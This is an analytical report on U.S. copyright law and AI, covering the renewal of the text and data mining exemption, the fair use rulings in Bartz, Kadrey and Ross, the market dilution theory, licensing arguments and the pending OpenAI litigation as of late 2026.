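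Hansen signed the sworn declaration. According to the petition, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Dartmouth and other universities had used the exemption or sought advice about it, and smaller institutions such as Haverford College had shown interest. Authors Alliance said that its workshops, consultations and talks had reached well over a thousand researchers, librarians and other academics. That figure shows interest rather than use, and the petition gives no count of existing corpora. According to the petition, fair use law "continues to evolve", but nothing new undermines the Office's reasoning in 2021 and 2024.

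The petition makes two arguments about licences. First, the available products still don't include all the texts that researchers need. Second, new products make no difference, because the exemption already excludes compilations made for text and data mining. The second argument should reassure a publisher who fears that researchers will unlock its ready-made dataset. But a publisher could argue that researchers should license the dataset instead of unlocking the novels one by one, and only the first argument answers that objection.

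On 28 October 2026 the Register announced that she intended to recommend renewing the exemptions for both books and films. The Association of Research Libraries, which belongs to the Library Copyright Alliance, reported two days later that she had also acknowledged the limitations of licences, as the petitioners had urged. Renewal would extend the 2024 terms unchanged until October 2030, so universities could keep giving outside scholars access to their corpora but could not send them copies. Changing those terms would require a separate petition and new evidence.

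## 2023 to 2026: the argument that AI training is fair use

Perlmutter approved copying for research without deciding whether a company may copy the same books to train a chatbot. Her office, the U.S. Copyright Office, was studying that question separately. On 30 August 2023 it opened an inquiry with a notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), which invited comment on whether AI required new legislation or regulation. The office received more than 10,000 comments.

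Authors Alliance published its views on the day the inquiry opened and filed its comment on 30 October. The Library Copyright Alliance's *Authors Alliance and LCA Reply Comments for Policy Study on Artificial Intelligence* records a second filing in December, which responded to the Federal Trade Commission. Authors Alliance did not mention the clinic when it announced the October comment, so this report attributes the arguments to Authors Alliance.

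Much of the comment described how writers were using generative AI. Some used it to brainstorm or edit late drafts, and authors without conventional publishers used it for marketing copy and book covers. Other writers took the opposite side in the inquiry, where the Authors Guild (2023) accused AI developers of "mass-scale infringement of our members' works".

### Whether training has a different purpose from reading

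To train a language model, a developer copies a huge collection of text and runs a program that repeatedly predicts the next word in it. After each batch of predictions, the program slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model. A chatbot uses those numbers to write new text.

Authors Alliance bases its argument that training is fair use on the rule that copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas. Courts had several times let people copy whole works to get at material that nobody owns, as in HathiTrust, Google Books and a case about a plagiarism-detection service that stored students' essays only to check other essays against them. Authors Alliance's *Copyright and Generative AI* likens training to these cases because a developer copies novels to extract patterns of language, while readers want the novels themselves. The October comment added that training is transformative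 whether the developer is a company or a nonprofit.

Unlike a search index, generative AI can write a novel. Authors Alliance conceded that this makes it "markedly different" from the earlier technologies, but replied that people who object on this ground confuse copying books to build a model with using the model to produce text. An author whose book appears in the output can sue over the output.

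Publishers deny that training extracts only patterns. According to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Files Amicus Brief in Meta AI Copyright Case* (2025), the Association of American Publishers argued that a model stores the authors' words themselves. Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, which partly supports the publishers' argument. Authors Alliance regarded such memorisation as rare.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling within days of each other, agreed with Authors Alliance on this point. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training the Claude models on the plaintiffs' books was highly transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found the same about training Meta's Llama models. Both defendants were commercial companies, so a profit motive evidently doesn't rule out a transformative purpose.

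The judges in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* took a different view. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross was building a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded by relevance. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The finished search engine showed users only the opinions, which have no copyright.

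Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025 over 2,243 headnotes. Authors Alliance (2025) supported Ross's appeal in an amicus brief signed by Karen E. Keller of the Delaware firm Shaw Keller, not by the clinic. It argued that Bibas had confused competing companies with competing uses, because lawyers read headnotes to understand cases, whereas Ross used them to teach software what a relevant answer looks like. It added that, on Bibas's reasoning, the "Oh, Pretty Woman" parody would be suspect just because both sides were in the music business.

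The appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". It was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

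Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. Bibas had stressed that only non-generative AI was before him, but the copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) found that distinction murky in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, argues that the ruling should worry generative AI companies facing lawsuits, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The worry has some basis, because Ross lost even though its product showed users none of Thomson Reuters' writing, while a chatbot can produce text that competes with the books it was trained on. But Ross had copied from one company to build a replacement for that company's product, and a general-purpose chatbot does not replace any particular novel. News publishers are closer to Thomson Reuters'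 position, because some readers will read a chatbot's summary of events instead of the article.

### Market dilution

In its comment, Authors Alliance said that a generative AI system was highly unlikely to harm the market for the books in its training data, because it is no substitute for a book that somebody wants to read. It also argued that courts should consider only the market for the work in the lawsuit, not the markets for similar works or the author's other works.

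Market dilution is the theory that large numbers of AI-generated works can count as market harm to an original work even when none of them copies it. Suppose a mystery novel about a village baker sells 10,000 copies a year. A company trains a model on it and thousands of other mysteries, and people use the model to publish 50,000 new village mysteries at a dollar each. None of them uses the novel's characters, plot or sentences. The next year the novel sells 6,000 copies because readers buy the cheaper mysteries instead.

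Traditionally the 4,000 lost sales would not count, since human rivals could lawfully have caused the same loss. Under the dilution theory they do count, because the company copied the novel to build the system that produces works that compete with it. Authors Alliance's 2023 formula does not settle this. The lost sales are of the book in the lawsuit, so the author could accept the formula and still claim them. The two sides disagree about which causes of lost sales copyright law should recognise.

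The Copyright Office endorsed the theory in May 2025, in its draft report on training from the inquiry. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the Office concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not. It was most favourable to noncommercial research whose outputs do not reproduce the works, and least favourable to copying from pirate sites to generate competing content when licences were available. The Office admitted that the question of dilution was new, but reasoned that the statute covers any effect on a work's market.

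Alsup and Chhabria split on the point a month later. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because no child can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases, but he ruled for Meta. *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, explains that he considered the use so transformative that the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. His remarks on dilution did not decide the case, so they do not bind other courts.

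That evidence may be hard to get. The mystery novelist would need to show how many of the 4,000 sales went to AI-made books and not to television or a weak economy. It would also be hard to show that copying this one novel made any difference, since a model trained on all the other mysteries would probably write mysteries just as well. The best reply is that courts consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and training a model requires a great many mysteries even if it may not require any particular one.

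### Why Alsup judged the pirated books separately

Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It meant to keep them all in a permanent central library, including books it might never use for training.

Alsup treated the library as a separate use, in keeping with the Supreme Court's instruction in *Warhol* to examine the particular use in dispute. Scanning the purchased books was fair because Anthropic merely replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But the pirated files replaced copies Anthropic could have bought, and the prospect of a later transformative use did not excuse that. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed the ruling as nuanced.

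*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the deal in July 2026. The money pays for past copying from pirate sites, so it is weak evidence of what a licence to train would cost.

Chhabria considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of the training they served, rather than as a separate act. Authors Alliance's summary of its 2023 comment does not discuss where developers get their copies, which turned out to be the most expensive issue in *Bartz*. The research exemptions that the clinic helped win avoid this problem because they require universities to acquire every work lawfully.

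### Whether developers should need licences

Authors Alliance argued against a licensing system for training, on the grounds that nobody needs a licence if training is fair use. It also argued that licensing would not work, because the datasets are too large for anyone to seek permission work by work, many owners are impossible to trace, and no suitable body exists to run the system. It saw the same problems in a compulsory licence, which owners cannot refuse, and in a collective licence, where one organisation collects fees for many owners. It also expected collective licensing to enrich large, established rightsholders at the expense of newcomers.

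The first reason assumes the conclusion that publishers dispute. They argue that lost licence fees are themselves market harm and therefore count against fair use. Their best precedent in New York is a 1994 case in which Texaco scientists photocopied journal articles. The appeals court counted the lost fees because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in a brief in the OpenAI litigation that robust licensing markets also exist for AI training. The Copyright Office's 2025 report counted lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, and Bibas counted the potential market for AI training data in *Ross*. Mills reports that the appeals court in *Ross* adopted a general rule against fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower and rests on direct competition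 and similar purpose.

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training, because wanting to be paid does not by itself entitle an owner to the fee. Sag (2026) adds in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that existing deals prove little, because companies may be paying for access to data or to avoid a lawsuit.

Sag argues that licensing is impractical because publicized licensing deals cover a tiny fraction of the text that the most advanced models need. This is persuasive for billions of web pages by unknown writers, but much less so for books from commercial publishers, who know whom to pay royalties to. The *Bartz* settlement covered nearly half a million books, and its administrators had to look for the copyright owners. Chhabria doubted that having to pay would stop AI development, and expected companies that really needed the books to find a way to pay for them.

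### Outputs that resemble a work, and the case for waiting

Authors Alliance wanted courts to judge AI outputs by substantial similarity, the existing test for whether one work takes too much of another's protected expression. A chatbot story that reproduced the fictional baker, the village and the plot in detail could infringe, but a new mystery about a different baker would not, because copyright doesn't protect the idea of a baker who solves crimes.

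The test works reasonably well once the author has seen the output. But most chatbot conversations are private, so an author may never learn of a copy. The test also cannot address dilution, which by definition involves works that are not substantially similar.

It is also unclear whether courts can separate outputs from training as neatly as Authors Alliance proposed. Sag, who largely agrees with it about training, imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He argues that it would be artificial to ignore those imitations when judging the copying that made them possible. He would analyse training and outputs separately but let how a developer handles outputs influence the judgment on training. This seems more realistic than a complete separation, and it would still protect a developer whose model rarely reproduces its training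 material.

AI outputs can be hard to sort, as the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics shows. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing, on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

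Authors Alliance also urged the Office to "wait and see" rather than recommend new legislation. It warned that laws about new technologies age badly and gave as an example the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the source of the ban on breaking digital locks. It acknowledged that rules outside copyright might one day secure credit or payment for authors. The Office's 2025 report came fairly close to this position, preferring to let licensing develop without government intervention for now. Waiting favors developers, who keep training while the courts deliberate and authors pay for the lawsuits. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, found the fair use question still unsettled in November 2026, three years after the comment.

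### The OpenAI litigation

The largest test is now in New York, where a judicial panel combined a dozen cases against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025. The plaintiffs include the Authors Guild, novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, *The New York Times* and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, which he can do only if they have no genuine dispute over the important facts.

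The Authors Guild (2026) says that OpenAI downloaded books from pirate sites and that "a torrent of AI-generated books" is now replacing human ones. Its evidence includes a statement by Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI employee whose "research mission" was to have the models write the last two books of Martin's unfinished fantasy series. The statement is evidence of what one employee hoped to do, but it does not show how many sales any author has lost. OpenAI (2026) asked Stein to reject the dilution theory and the claim for lost licence fees.

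The Justice Department had already sided with OpenAI on fair use. Its 1 September statement, as Sag describes it, called training highly transformative and said that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. The department suggested that under the dilution theory, the young Joan Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published, because she had typed out his stories to learn how his sentences worked. It also called the Register's reasoning on dilution "threadbare". Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* notes that the government wants a practical rule, whereas the Office had described a spectrum of cases. The statement does not bind Stein, and the administration that issued it was trying to remove the Register at the time.

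On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither side. At least 44 of them discuss dilution. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed for the defendants and devoted its brief to dilution. Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" and argues that the fourth factor covers copies that substitute for an author's expression, not new works that compete for the same readers. This argument is better than the 2023 formula because it explains why the baker novel's lost sales should not count. Authors Alliance also warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If courts recognised dilution as a harm, a publisher might use it against a human writer who had copied novels to study a genre.

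The plaintiffs' supporters answer that scale changes the effect on authors. The Association of American Publishers told Stein that publishers risk losing revenue and visibility to books "built on the backs of their own works". To decide whether a difference in scale justifies a different rule, the judge has to choose a view of what copyright is for, and the precedents do not clearly settle that choice.

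Pamela Samuelson did not join Authors Alliance's brief for the defendants. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists her and another law professor, Christopher Jon Sprigman, among those who supported neither party. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also filed a brief supporting neither side. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not.

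Stein has already dismissed one claim about digital locks. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated Section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a site's owner wants automated programs to avoid. Stein held that such instructions are merely requests and do not control access.

The fair use motions were still pending in November 2026. Stein must follow the New York appeals court that decided the HathiTrust, Google Books and Texaco cases, and the *Ross* ruling does not bind him. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the *Kadrey* authors, in California, asked Chhabria in June for permission to appeal, pointing to the differing rulings. Another California judge, Charles Breyer, has scheduled a hearing for 18 December in a similar case against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML (PayAuthors, *Summary judgment hearing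 in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML*, 2026).
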